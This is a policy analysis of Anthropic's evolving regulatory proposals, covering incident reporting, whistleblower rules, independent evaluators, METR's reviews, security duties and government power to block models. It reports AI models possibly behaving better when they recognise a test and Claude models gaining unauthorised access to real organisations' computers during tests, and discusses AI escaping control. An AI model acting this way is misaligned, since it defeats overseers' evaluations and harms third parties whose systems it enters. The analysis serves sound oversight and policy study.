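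In 2025 Anthropic wanted developers to certify on a public website that they were following their frameworks, and to confirm before deployment that they had put them into practice. In June 2026 it instead proposed that developers send a government agency a certificate each year, with penalties for material misrepresentation. This would give the agency firmer evidence if a company lied. But the public would learn less unless the agency published the certificates, and a company could release several models between certificates.

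### Incidents: the 15-day rule returns

Anthropic's July 2025 framework did not mention incident reports. The June 2026 federal proposal sets a 15-day deadline for them, which Anthropic had already sought in July 2024, when it asked California to replace the 72-hour deadline in SB 1047. Drawing on its experience of deploying models, Anthropic argued that the shorter limit was "more likely to distract people trying to respond". California used 15 days in SB 53, but New York kept 72 hours in the RAISE Act, which Amodei counts among the laws Anthropic helped to pass. Anthropic's proposal would therefore give developers five times as long to report as New York does.

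It also leaves out California and New York's rule that a developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. If a model escaped its developer's control, injured someone and could soon hurt others, the developer would have a day to alert the police or another public safety agency in those states, but 15 days under Anthropic's text. Anthropic may have thought an emergency rule too obvious to spell out, or assumed that other laws would cover it. Its 2024 argument about distraction doesn't justify the omission, because a short warning to the police takes much less work than a full incident report.

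Anthropic is a little stricter than California about when the reporting deadline starts. Its 15 days would run from when a developer discovers an incident or learns facts that would give it a reasonable belief that one has occurred. California counts only from discovery, which gives a company more room to investigate before the deadline starts. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) also uses the reasonable-belief test.

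The June definition of an incident is also broader because Anthropic would require a report when a model's weights are stolen, even if no one is hurt. Under both state laws, the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Neither law's theft clause would apply if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and did nothing visible with them. Anthropic's definition restores the approach of the July 2025 draft of SB 53, which covered the theft of weights without requiring injury.

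New York's law lets developers satisfy the state's reporting rule by following a federal one, but only if the state finds the federal rule substantially equivalent or stricter. The federal plan's 15-day deadline is very unlikely to pass that test, because New York's is 72 hours. Developers would then have to meet both deadlines unless Congress overrode New York's.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

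Anthropic's clearest reversal in this area is on contractors. In 2024 it wanted SB 1047's whistleblower rules to exclude them, but it now wants whistleblower rules to cover them. In 2024 it also wanted the bill to protect only reports of false statements about a company's safety protocol and of failures to comply with it. The anonymous channel it proposed in June 2026 would also take reports of activities that pose serious public safety risks.

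Anthropic's June position is still partly consistent with its complaint that the 2024 bill would put new requirements on thousands of outside businesses, from data labellers to food vendors. The June duties fall on the developer alone, so a catering company would not have to set up a reporting system. But Anthropic doesn't limit the reporting channel to contractors who do safety work, so a food vendor's employee might well be able to use it.

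The July 2025 draft of SB 53 took a middle course, covering outside organisations only if they supplied goods or services related to assessing or managing catastrophic risk. Legislators dropped these organisations before passage, and the final law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. Other employees keep their general protection under California's labour code. Anthropic now asks for more protection for contractors than either state gives.

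Anthropic's position on penalties also became stricter. In 2025 it wanted developers to have 30 days to correct a violation before paying a fine. The June 2026 proposal omits this grace period and ties penalties to global annual revenue. The maximum fines under state law are small relative to these companies' revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.01% for one with $10 billion. Whether the June fines would be larger in practice depends on a percentage that Anthropic leaves to legislators.

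Anthropic would authorise penalties for failing to carry out evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents, and it would prohibit false statements. But its list of finable failures does not include failing to publish a system card or a risk report. Those failures appear only among the violations in the optional part of its policy framework, which describes ways to block or deter unsafe models. A legislature that adopted only the recommended provisions could therefore require developers to publish risk reports without stating a fine for those that don't. The list also omits a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework, which both California and New York punish directly. This may be loose drafting, since Anthropic does say that developers must follow their frameworks, but a statute would need to add the missing penalties.

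### How much of this Anthropic already did

Anthropic has treated voluntary policies as prototypes for regulation since at least 2024. In its July letter that year, it described the safety protocols in SB 1047 as "broadly similar in spirit" to its Responsible Scaling Policy. It said it had applied the policy to two major product launches and found it a "reasonable burden" for companies able to train a $100 million model. A year later, it wrote that the framework it wanted in law was "akin to" this policy, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar policies.

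The risk report proposed in June 2026 follows this pattern closely. Anthropic introduced risk reports for itself in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, less than four months before it proposed that the law require them. It promised a report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk. The proposed legal duty has nearly the same scope and would require a report every six months, the longest interval Anthropic allowed itself. The proposal omits Anthropic's commitments to give its reasoning on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and to publish a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals against which it will grade its progress.

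Anthropic was already publishing system cards and a safety framework, and SB 53 already required it to report incidents within 15 days, so it would take on only a few new obligations. It would have to certify its compliance to a federal agency each year, report the theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt, and open its whistleblower channel to contractors if it had not already done so. Its risk reports would have to cover cyber operations, which are not among the four capability thresholds in version 3.0 of its policy, although Anthropic already assesses them for its California compliance document. It would also face regular outside review, which its own policy required only in some circumstances, and fines that rise with its global revenue.

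The publication duties resemble what Anthropic already does, as the self-interest reading predicts. They would cost Anthropic little, and the risk report in particular would give it a head start over any competitor that had never written one. But the same resemblance would appear if Anthropic had tried the practices on itself and then recommended them to legislators, so it can't show which motive was at work. The likely size of the advantage is better evidence, and it seems small. Two reports a year are a minor expense for a company with over $500 million in AI revenue, and the companies best able to challenge Anthropic can pay most easily.

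Version 3.0 also provides a reason, largely unrelated to hurting rivals, for Anthropic to want a law. Under earlier versions, Anthropic had promised to reduce the risks from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It withdrew that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The usual answer to such a problem is a rule that binds every large developer. That rule would benefit Anthropic as well as anyone who wants careful companies to stay careful.

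The disclosure duties would restore only part of what Anthropic gave up. The policy recommends that all developers in the industry make a strong argument that their models won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Under Anthropic's June publication rules, developers would describe their safeguards and assess the remaining risk, but they wouldn't have to show that their models meet a set level of safety.

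The law also wouldn't make the Responsible Scaling Policy itself binding. For SB 53, Anthropic wrote a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" and announced that the older policy would stay voluntary. It could do the same under a federal statute. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions since February, and Anthropic would remain free to keep revising it at that rate. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic doesn't treat its roadmap goals as hard commitments. Mowshowitz was blunter in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on thezvi, calling the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". A statute like the June proposal would make one part of that plan compulsory. Anthropic could rewrite its goals and safeguards, but it would have to keep publishing an account of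 the risk at least twice a year.

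## Outside evaluation, security and public preparedness

A risk report is a company's judgement of its own models, and outsiders usually lack the data to tell whether it is sound. In June 2026 Anthropic therefore also asked that developers engage independent evaluators. It had wanted outsiders to check AI models since 2023, and its first requests were in some ways stricter than its latest.

### The requests of 2023 to 2025

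In June 2023 Anthropic proposed that governments fund research to set a risk threshold and then require developers to evaluate all models against it. If a model exceeded the threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, the developer would have to halt deployment and notify regulators. Anthropic also wanted outside red teaming to be required before release, but only once good outside testers were available, because almost everyone with the skills worked at an AI company at the time.

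A month later Amodei gave senators a fuller version. He compared future AI models to cars and aeroplanes, and proposed that developers test them at regular checkpoints during training as well as before release, so that they could deal with a dangerous ability before training continued. Seven AI companies had just promised the White House that they would test their models voluntarily, and Amodei suggested that legislators make the tests compulsory for all models and set standards a model must pass before deployment. He accepted that this might slow AI development substantially and said a slowdown "may be a necessary outcome".

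He also warned that the science of testing AI was far less developed than the science of testing aircraft. He wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to oversee the work. Anthropic had already recommended adding $15 million to NIST's funding for AI.

In March 2024 Anthropic still expected outside testing to become compulsory eventually, but it wanted trials first. It sketched a system in which every frontier model would go through a fast automated test, and any model flagged by that test would go through a slower one led by human experts. Government agencies would run a few tests, mainly on national security, while universities and private firms would do the rest, much as accountants audit company books. Anthropic thought easy tests that didn't measure safety would achieve nothing, while accurate tests that were hard to run would favour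 rich companies.

SB 1047 would have made audits compulsory in California. In its August letter on the bill, Anthropic (2024) worried that a state agency could issue binding requirements for private auditors, and that the auditors would have to judge vague matters such as whether a developer had taken "reasonable care". Anthropic objected to the state's control over auditors but not to auditors as such, and in the same letter it recommended third-party auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable.

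In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic asked the government to become able to test AI models itself. It wanted the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, have NIST develop national security tests with the intelligence agencies, and provide classified computers to run them on. It now said developers should be required to test for critical national security risks only if evidence of such risks emerged. Anthropic reported in the same document that its newest model had become worryingly better at parts of biological weapons development, so it may have thought this condition was close to being met.

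Outside testing then almost disappeared from Anthropic's legislative requests. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed that developers certify their own compliance, and none of the proposal's core principles mentioned an outside evaluator. Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because testing methods went out of date within months. It was still interested in testing. That month it welcomed the safety testing in the White House's AI Action Plan, and in comments on a California working group's draft report it mentioned that it already used third-party testers. But it did not press for a legal duty to test in either text.

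### How an evaluation would work under the June proposal

Anthropic brought the outsiders back in the Advanced AI Framework. The process would run as follows:

1. The developer tests its own models for the four listed risks and writes its system cards and risk report.
2. Within six months of the law's enactment, the developer engages at least one qualified evaluator. It must do so "regularly" after that, though Anthropic gives no interval.
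3. The evaluator receives unredacted copies of the latest risk report and system cards, and access to the developer's most capable models. It can ask about the models, the safeguards and the likelihood of catastrophe, and the developer must give reasonable answers.
4. The evaluator publishes a review of the latest risk report. The review covers whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning holds up, whether the redactions were appropriate and how much they matter, and whether the evaluator disagrees with the main claims, especially on the level of risk.

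Evaluators could not disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but they would generally be free to publish anything else, including complaints about how the developer treated them.

Evaluators could not have a financial interest in the developer, and individual reviewers could not have major conflicts of interest. They would have to certify their independence, which might mean disclosing their funding, shareholdings, board seats and employment. Anthropic also suggests cooling-off periods before an evaluator's staff can take certain new jobs.

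Even a certified evaluator that owns no shares in a developer may depend on that developer's fees, and a harsh review could lose the evaluator next year's contract. Anthropic doesn't explain whether an ordinary fee counts as a financial interest. It does recognise the related danger of "evaluator shopping", in which companies choose the most lenient evaluator. Its remedies are a common industry fund to pay evaluators, government ratings of their work, and random assignment of highly rated evaluators to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. These would help a great deal, but Anthropic says only that governments could adopt them. A legislature could follow the core recommendation without them, and each developer would then choose its own evaluator and probably pay it.

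### The aviation model and the missing deadline

In his essay, Amodei proposes the stricter requirement that models above a compute threshold undergo "mandatory testing by a qualified third party". He compares this with the work of the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify a new type of aircraft before an American airline can carry passengers in it.

The framework contains no equivalent rule. The developer runs the required tests. The evaluator must "examine" the relevant models and give its own assessment of the risks, but its published review covers only the latest risk report. The framework doesn't require that review before each release. Suppose a developer publishes a risk report on 1 March and releases a much more capable model on 1 April. The next risk report is due on 1 September. If the evaluator takes two months to review it, the public will have used the new model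 for seven months before any outsider has to publish an assessment of it.

With access to the developer's most capable models and latest system cards, an evaluator might review the new model sooner. Anthropic also expects some outsiders to have access before deployment, since its security rules cover them. Under the optional enforcement powers, an agency could act if a required evaluation was missing or had found serious danger. However, none of these provisions requires the outside review to happen before deployment.

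Anthropic could have asked for both regular reviews and checks before release, since the two are compatible. There is a reasonable argument for a regular schedule, because companies under pressure to launch can easily rush a pre-release check. In 2023, Anthropic proposed dealing with the shortage of evaluators by building up the supply and then making outside red teaming a condition of release. The June framework includes plans for building the supply but doesn't commit to requiring outside red teaming before release.

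Anthropic's June position therefore goes much further than its July 2025 proposal, and it would let evaluators see and publish more than any of its earlier requests would have. The 2023 testimony went further on testing during training, on requiring models to pass tests before release, and on the range of risks, since Amodei suggested that tests could also cover matters such as bias and privacy.

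### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

Anthropic had already tried much of this process with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei named the center as a developer of tests for AI systems escaping control.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work or otherwise act against their intentions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more, partly because the model might behave better when it recognised a test. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, evidence that an evaluator working before release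 would not have.

The next review was more critical. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research, because it couldn't replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of its tests had become too easy to settle this, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several faults in that survey. The lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. The survey also opened by telling employees that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher danger level in or out. METR thought it plausible that this opening and the survey's title made employees somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled out the higher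 level.

Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was fifteen employees who answered below 50% and one missing answer, which a reader of the public report could not have discovered. METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of its own tests and the model's months of public use, but it judged the evidence in the report inadequate.

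METR began this review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. In between, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review did not cover. The seven-month gap in the example above is therefore plausible.

The four topics that Anthropic listed in June for evaluators' reviews closely match those METR used in March. The framework would make an important change to METR's position by giving it more freedom to publish. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the May review, although it didn't use that right or redact anything. Evaluators could hardly be as free to publish as Anthropic proposes if developers kept that right.

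Outside reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much access matters. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". METR received extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

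Readers can't check much of the basis for that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe what was missing. The June framework protects confidential intellectual property, so it would probably allow the same redactions, and the public would often have to trust the evaluator instead of the company. That is an improvement if the evaluator is independent, so the optional rules on how evaluators are funded and assigned are more important than they look.

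Even preparing for an outside review can uncover mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during tests. Anthropic found three in its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, and came across the fourth while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The fourth incident dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model whose sabotage risk METR had reviewed in March. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

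All of these reviews depended on Anthropic's consent. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*, on thezvi, that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. A statute would make such reviews mandatory.

### Auditors by 31 December: the White House Accord

The largest developers may have outside auditors before Congress passes any law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Officials met the six companies again in early December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.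 *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews.

That is faster than Anthropic's framework, which would give developers six months after a law passed, but a company that missed the deadline would break only a voluntary commitment. Each company also hires its own auditor, which makes evaluator shopping possible. An audit of internal controls can show that a company followed its procedures without showing that its models are safe, whereas Anthropic's evaluators would have to say whether they agreed with the company's estimate of the danger.

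The administration has sent mixed signals about going further. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. But *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

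### Security duties

Outside evaluators need deep access to models, which gives thieves another way to steal them. Anthropic therefore wants security rules for evaluators as well as developers, especially where outsiders use versions of a model with weakened safeguards. The four incidents described above show the need for these rules. All of them happened during tests built by one evaluation partner, in which the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards and a misconfiguration connected them to the open internet.

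Developers would have to run a security programme that protects model weights, the computers that train and run the models, and internal development against both insiders and outside attackers. They would publish a general description of the programme and give the agency details on request. They would also have to test their defences regularly by attacking them, and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found and their progress in fixing them.

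Amodei told senators in 2023 that frontier companies should have to meet stringent cybersecurity standards for storing their models. In March 2025 Anthropic asked mainly for government help and incentives: intelligence sharing, faster security clearances, new NIST standards, and purchasing rules that rewarded good security. Its July 2025 principles included no security duty. The June 2026 proposal returns to the compulsory approach of 2023 and adds much more detail. The reports on penetration tests, the rules for evaluators, and the concern with distillation (training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities) are new.

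Anthropic's framework sets no minimum standard for security. A security programme must be "scaled to the consequences of compromise", and the developer would make the first judgement of what that means. One company could prepare for a foreign intelligence service and another only for criminal gangs, and both could claim to comply. The framework doesn't repeat Anthropic's 2025 request for NIST to write security standards for AI computing clusters, which would have helped set a minimum. Poor security is also not among the failures that an agency could punish with fines, although a developer that lied about its security could face penalties. Anthropic writes that developers should monitor for distillation attacks, but the provision it recommends only creates channels for reporting them.

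### Public defences against biological and cyber attack

The second part of the framework is meant to make attacks harder and recovery easier wherever the attacker's abilities come from, because rules for a few large developers can't stop an attacker who uses another company's model. Anthropic makes 13 recommendations on biological threats and 15 on cyber threats, and argues that governments should start now because such defences take years to build.

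On biology, it would require companies that make DNA to order, and manufacturers of benchtop DNA printers, to screen requests for dangerous sequences and verify customers who ask for sequences of concern. It would also place privately funded laboratories under enforceable safety rules. Governments would build monitoring systems that can detect both known and unfamiliar pathogens, stockpile reusable respirators for essential workers, and invest in antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. Doctors could use these drugs while scientists identified a new pathogen and developed a specific treatment.

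The cyber measures respond more directly to models such as Mythos. Anthropic wants the national cybersecurity agency to be able to handle 10 to 100 times as many reported flaws as it does now, each in under seven days. Operators of critical infrastructure would face binding rules on how often they install fixes. Because a small water utility or rural hospital may have nobody to do this work, the government would pay for engineers to help. It would also keep a reserve of specialised electricity and water equipment, which can take a long time to replace after a destructive attack.

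Anthropic had requested almost none of this before, although, as it acknowledges, specialists have worked on these subjects for decades. Amodei devoted much of his 2023 testimony to biological weapons, but the remedies he proposed concerned chips, model security, testing and research. Anthropic's summary of its 2025 White House submission listed six areas, none of them about public health or defending water and power systems. The main proposals carried over from earlier positions are government tests of models' cyber abilities and intelligence sharing. In 2023 Anthropic also asked regulators to clarify how companies could cooperate on safety under antitrust law. It now goes further, asking for antitrust exemptions and legal protection for sharing information about threats.

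The recommendations are easy to support partly because Anthropic doesn't give their costs or rank them. It calls them "priorities and directions rather than finished policy designs". The recommendations are also poor evidence about Anthropic's motives. Most of the new burdens would fall on governments, DNA manufacturers, software vendors and infrastructure operators. Some measures could bring business to AI companies, such as public funding for AI-assisted software repair and for drug discovery partnerships, but Anthropic has nothing obvious to gain from respirators or spare electrical relays.

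### Loss of control: one paragraph

The second part of the framework covers loss of control and automated research together in one paragraph and recommends no measures. Anthropic explains that the field is less developed and needs more work from governments, researchers and industry. It sees promise in ways to detect and respond to AI systems that have escaped their developers' control, and in ways to contain them or shut them down. It doesn't propose a lead agency, a budget or a date.

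In 2023, Amodei warned that autonomous systems could escape control and proposed tests for this. The June framework keeps the tests and adds incident reports, but both depend largely on the developer noticing that something has gone wrong. In the January incident, Opus 4.6 broke into a real organisation's computers, and Anthropic did not notice until August. The model had been told it was in a simulation, so it was not deliberately escaping. A public body able to detect such activity might have caught the break-in sooner.

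## Government power to block a model

If an independent evaluator published a review concluding that a model is dangerous, the model would stay on the market unless the developer withdrew it or a government intervened. In 2024 Anthropic asked California to give up most of the power to intervene before a disaster. In June 2026 it asked for a way to "block or deter" the deployment of dangerous models. It left legislators to choose among several versions of that power, the lightest of which would rely on fines alone.

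### What Anthropic objected to in SB 1047

California's SB 1047 changed several times during 2024. The March version would have required a developer to decide before training a model whether it could reasonably rule out dangerous abilities, and to certify its answer under penalty of perjury, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). It would also have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to issue safety standards and review the certificates.

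The June version focused more on release. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill, developers could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain causes, or comparably grave harm. From 2028, a developer would also need a certificate from an auditor accredited by the Division before release. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30% for later violations. If there was harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also ask a court to order the model shut down or deleted.

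Anthropic's July 2024 letter addressed a version close to this one. Anthropic's main objection was that the state could seek large penalties before anyone was hurt if a safety plan fell short of standards that were still vague or unwritten. Its own leaders had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy, and they still found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. Anthropic doubted that officials who had never built a frontier model would do better. It also reported, and considered reasonable, a worry that the Division's "opinions or political agenda" might lead it to harm developers and start-ups.

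Anthropic therefore asked legislators to abolish the Division and to allow early action only when a developer had no safety plan, had not carried out its plan, or had made false statements about it, or when a catastrophe was imminent. It also wanted to replace deletion of a model with "full securing", in which the developer would keep a minimal number of heavily protected copies.

The proposal would otherwise rely mostly on liability. For example, terrorists might use a model to help make a pathogen, and the developer's safety plan might turn out to lack a test that all its competitors ran. If that gap had materially contributed to the attack, the developer would share liability for the deaths. Anthropic called this "the core of the proposal". It argued that a court would not blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist's use of a laptop, because the manufacturer can't realistically prevent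 it, but a developer can train a model to refuse.

This plan was attractive because developers know their own models best and would have a financial reason to use that knowledge. Legislators who doubted that catastrophic risk was real could also vote for it, since a company that shared their doubts could ignore the risk and accept the consequences. The plan's weakness is that a developer facing claims for a pandemic would go bankrupt long before paying for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it less than the size of the harm would justify.

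Legislators accepted part of Anthropic's plan. They dropped the Division from the bill but gave some of its powers to the state's Government Operations Agency. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), made the quality of a developer's plan relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care, as Anthropic had wanted. A developer would pay the large penalties only if a violation caused harm or created an imminent threat. In its August letter, Anthropic described the amended bill as halfway between its own version and the original.

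But the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, and the attorney general could seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, for any violation. The state could therefore have blocked a model through the courts. If a developer had released a model with very weak safeguards against helping with nerve agents, for example, the state could have asked a judge to order it off the market before anyone used it in an attack.

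Anthropic warned in August that injunctions were "still a vector for overreach", and urged the state to use its powers with restraint if the bill became law. It nevertheless judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. It added that detailed rules might make more sense once the industry knew which precautions worked, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years". It gave aerospace and cars as examples of mature industries where such rules often work.

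### From incentives to disclosure

After Newsom's veto, Anthropic became less specific about enforcement. In October 2024 it argued that transparency alone would let a company publish a very weak safety plan without consequence, so regulation should also give companies an incentive to write good ones. It suggested that regulators could name the threats every plan must address, set standards for the plans, or compare companies' plans and hold to account any company that fell obviously below the rest. It said it was uncertain which mechanism was best.

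Under some of these options, officials would judge the content of a company's plan before any harm occurred, which Anthropic had opposed in July. The October post mentioned liability, the core of the July plan, at most by implication, in a passing reference to indirect mechanisms. By October, Anthropic was therefore already more open to government standards than it had been in the July letter, and less committed to lawsuits.

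Anthropic's July 2025 proposal was much narrower. Anthropic warned against rigid government standards and wanted enforcement to focus on companies guilty of "purposeful misconduct". A developer that followed its own framework and described a dangerous model honestly could have kept selling it. Anthropic called disclosure an interim step, which left room for something stronger, but it did not say what that would be.

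### The June 2026 design

The Advanced AI Framework firmly recommends civil penalties, whistleblower protections and a ban on false statements, whatever else a legislature decides, but none of these would let an agency block a model.

That power comes under the heading of "possible approaches". In the version Anthropic sketches, a government agency reads the system cards, risk reports and independent reviews and looks for any of four violations:

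1. The developer has not completed and published the required documents and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do a proper job.
4. The developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophe in one of the four listed categories, even with their safeguards.

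The first three concern procedure, so a developer could face sanctions over a harmless model because it had hired an unsuitable evaluator. This is stricter than it looks, and probably necessary, because without those three a developer could most easily avoid the fourth by making sure that no competent evaluator examined the model.

If the agency found a violation, it could pursue fines for deploying models with inadequately controlled risks. It could also seek to stop the developer from deploying further covered models until the developer had corrected the violation. It could seek restrictions on a model already in use only "in extreme cases".

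Anthropic then offers three safeguards against abuse of the power:

- **Court enforcement.** The agency would have to sue, and a court would decide. If a catastrophe was imminent, the law could let a remedy take effect at once and lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it, or it could put the lawsuit on a fast track.
- **Cabined discretion.** The agency could act only on the four violations and never on its own assessment of the risk.
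- **Consistent treatment and judicial review.** The agency would hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standards, and a developer could challenge a remedy quickly in court.

Legislators could combine the remedies and safeguards in different ways, so two very different laws would both fit the proposal. One would require the agency to sue to obtain even a fine. Another would allow the agency to order a model off the market on its own authority, and the developer would have to go to court to return it to the market. Anthropic suggests that legislators could begin with a lighter option and revisit the choice as models improve and evaluators gain experience.

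The first safeguard oddly reverses Anthropic's earlier position. In August 2024, Anthropic regarded the attorney general's ability to seek a court order before any harm as a route to overreach. In June 2026, it offered much the same arrangement as a protection against overreach. The positions differ partly because the arrangement was first compared with an agency that couldn't act until after a disaster, and later with one that could simply issue an order, which is a greater power than suing early.

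In his essay, Amodei treats both the power and the protections against abuse as requirements. In the framework both are on a menu.

### When an evaluator finds danger

Suppose a developer releases a model in March. In May an independent evaluator concludes that the model, with its safeguards working, poses a significant risk of helping someone make a biological weapon. That is the fourth violation. If Congress had adopted the full set of remedies, the agency could seek a fine and a ban on the developer's next model until the developer fixed the problem. To take the March model away from users, the agency would have to show that the case was extreme.

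In this case the agency has real power to block a model, but it could stop the next model more easily than the one that caused the alarm. That seems backwards for software that helps people make weapons. Anthropic may have been concerned about disrupting customers who already depend on a model.

If the evaluator had early access and reached the same conclusion in February, before release, the agency might not be able to act yet. The fourth violation covers models "as deployed", which could mean models already in use. In that case, the agency would have to wait until the release. But the phrase may only mean that evaluators should judge a model with its safeguards switched on, in which case the agency could act in February. A statute would have to settle this, because a few weeks of public access might be enough for an attacker. If the developer planned to publish the model's weights, acting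 after release would be no use.

The fourth violation also gives developers an incentive to understate risk. A developer that honestly reports a significant risk in its own models gives the agency grounds to act against it, while one that describes the same risk as "low but not negligible" does not. The independent review should correct for this if the evaluator is willing to say it disagrees. But Anthropic doesn't define "significant" or explain what should happen if a developer engages two evaluators and only one finds danger.

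### When only officials are worried

In the second case, an intelligence agency learns that a terrorist group has been getting useful help from a model. Officials no longer believe the developer, which rated the danger as low in its last risk report, or the evaluator, which agreed.

If Congress had adopted cabined discretion, the regulator could not act on that belief. It could share the intelligence with the evaluator and ask for a new assessment, but Anthropic gives evaluators no deadline for responding. Officials could also look for one of the procedural violations, such as the evaluator having too little time or lacking expertise in biology. Anthropic suggests that the agency might judge evaluators' qualifications case by case, which would give officials some room to act in an emergency, but also to block a model on a pretext.

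The June 2026 proposal would give the government less power to act on an imminent catastrophic risk than Anthropic accepted in its July 2024 letter. The letter would have let California act without waiting for an auditor's view. Under the June proposal, imminent danger speeds up the remedy, but the agency still seems to need one of the four violations before it can act.

The restriction follows from Anthropic's earlier objection to the Frontier Model Division. If officials can't act on their own opinion of a model, their politics matter less. But the rule restrains officials who have sound intelligence as much as those who have a grudge. Adding imminent risk as a fifth ground, with a remedy that expires unless a judge confirms it within days, would solve most of this problem.

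Limits on the government's discretion could also fail by leaving officials too much power. Anthropic would ideally like a government agency to become able to evaluate models, and says this could eventually supplement or even replace private evaluators. If the same agency also enforced the law, an official worried about a model could write the evaluation that established the violation needed to block it. The limits would mean very little unless Congress gave the two jobs to separate bodies.

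### Whether this is a licence before release

In the week after the directive against Fable 5, Mowshowitz described Anthropic's request on thezvi as "a prior restraint licensing regime beyond some compute threshold". Prior restraint means forbidding something in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. He was commenting on Amodei's five-point summary, and his phrase is a fair description of the essay, which uses aviation as a model.

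The term "licensing" doesn't fit the framework as well. A licence requirement stops a company from releasing a product without approval, whereas the framework lets a developer release a model without asking anyone, and the agency has to find a violation before it can object. The exception is a developer already in violation: if the agency obtained a ban on its further models, it would need official agreement that it had fixed the problem before it could release anything covered by the rules. Anthropic does use the word "licensing" in the text, but applies it to evaluators.

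The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 was closer to a licence, because from 2028 every developer would have needed an accredited auditor's certificate before release, but the Assembly committee said the bill did not create "a state-sponsored licensing regime". Anthropic's current proposal is looser on this point than the bill, which the company refused to support.

With a small change, Congress could turn the framework into something much like a licence. Under the framework, a missing evaluation is already a violation. If a statute required the independent evaluation before each release, any developer that released a model without one would be breaking the law. The evaluator would in effect hold a veto, since a finding of significant risk would also be a violation. The accuracy of most of Mowshowitz's description therefore depends on when evaluations must take place, which Anthropic leaves open.

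### Continuity with 2024, or a reversal

Anthropic can point to its August 2024 letter, in which it wrote that prescriptive rules might suit the field in as little as two to three years. The framework appeared almost 22 months later. Anthropic also used aerospace as an example in the letter, and Amodei has since chosen the aviation regulator as his model. Anthropic recommended third-party auditors in the same letter, and in the June design the evaluator makes the crucial technical judgement. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei had already suggested that models should have to pass tests.

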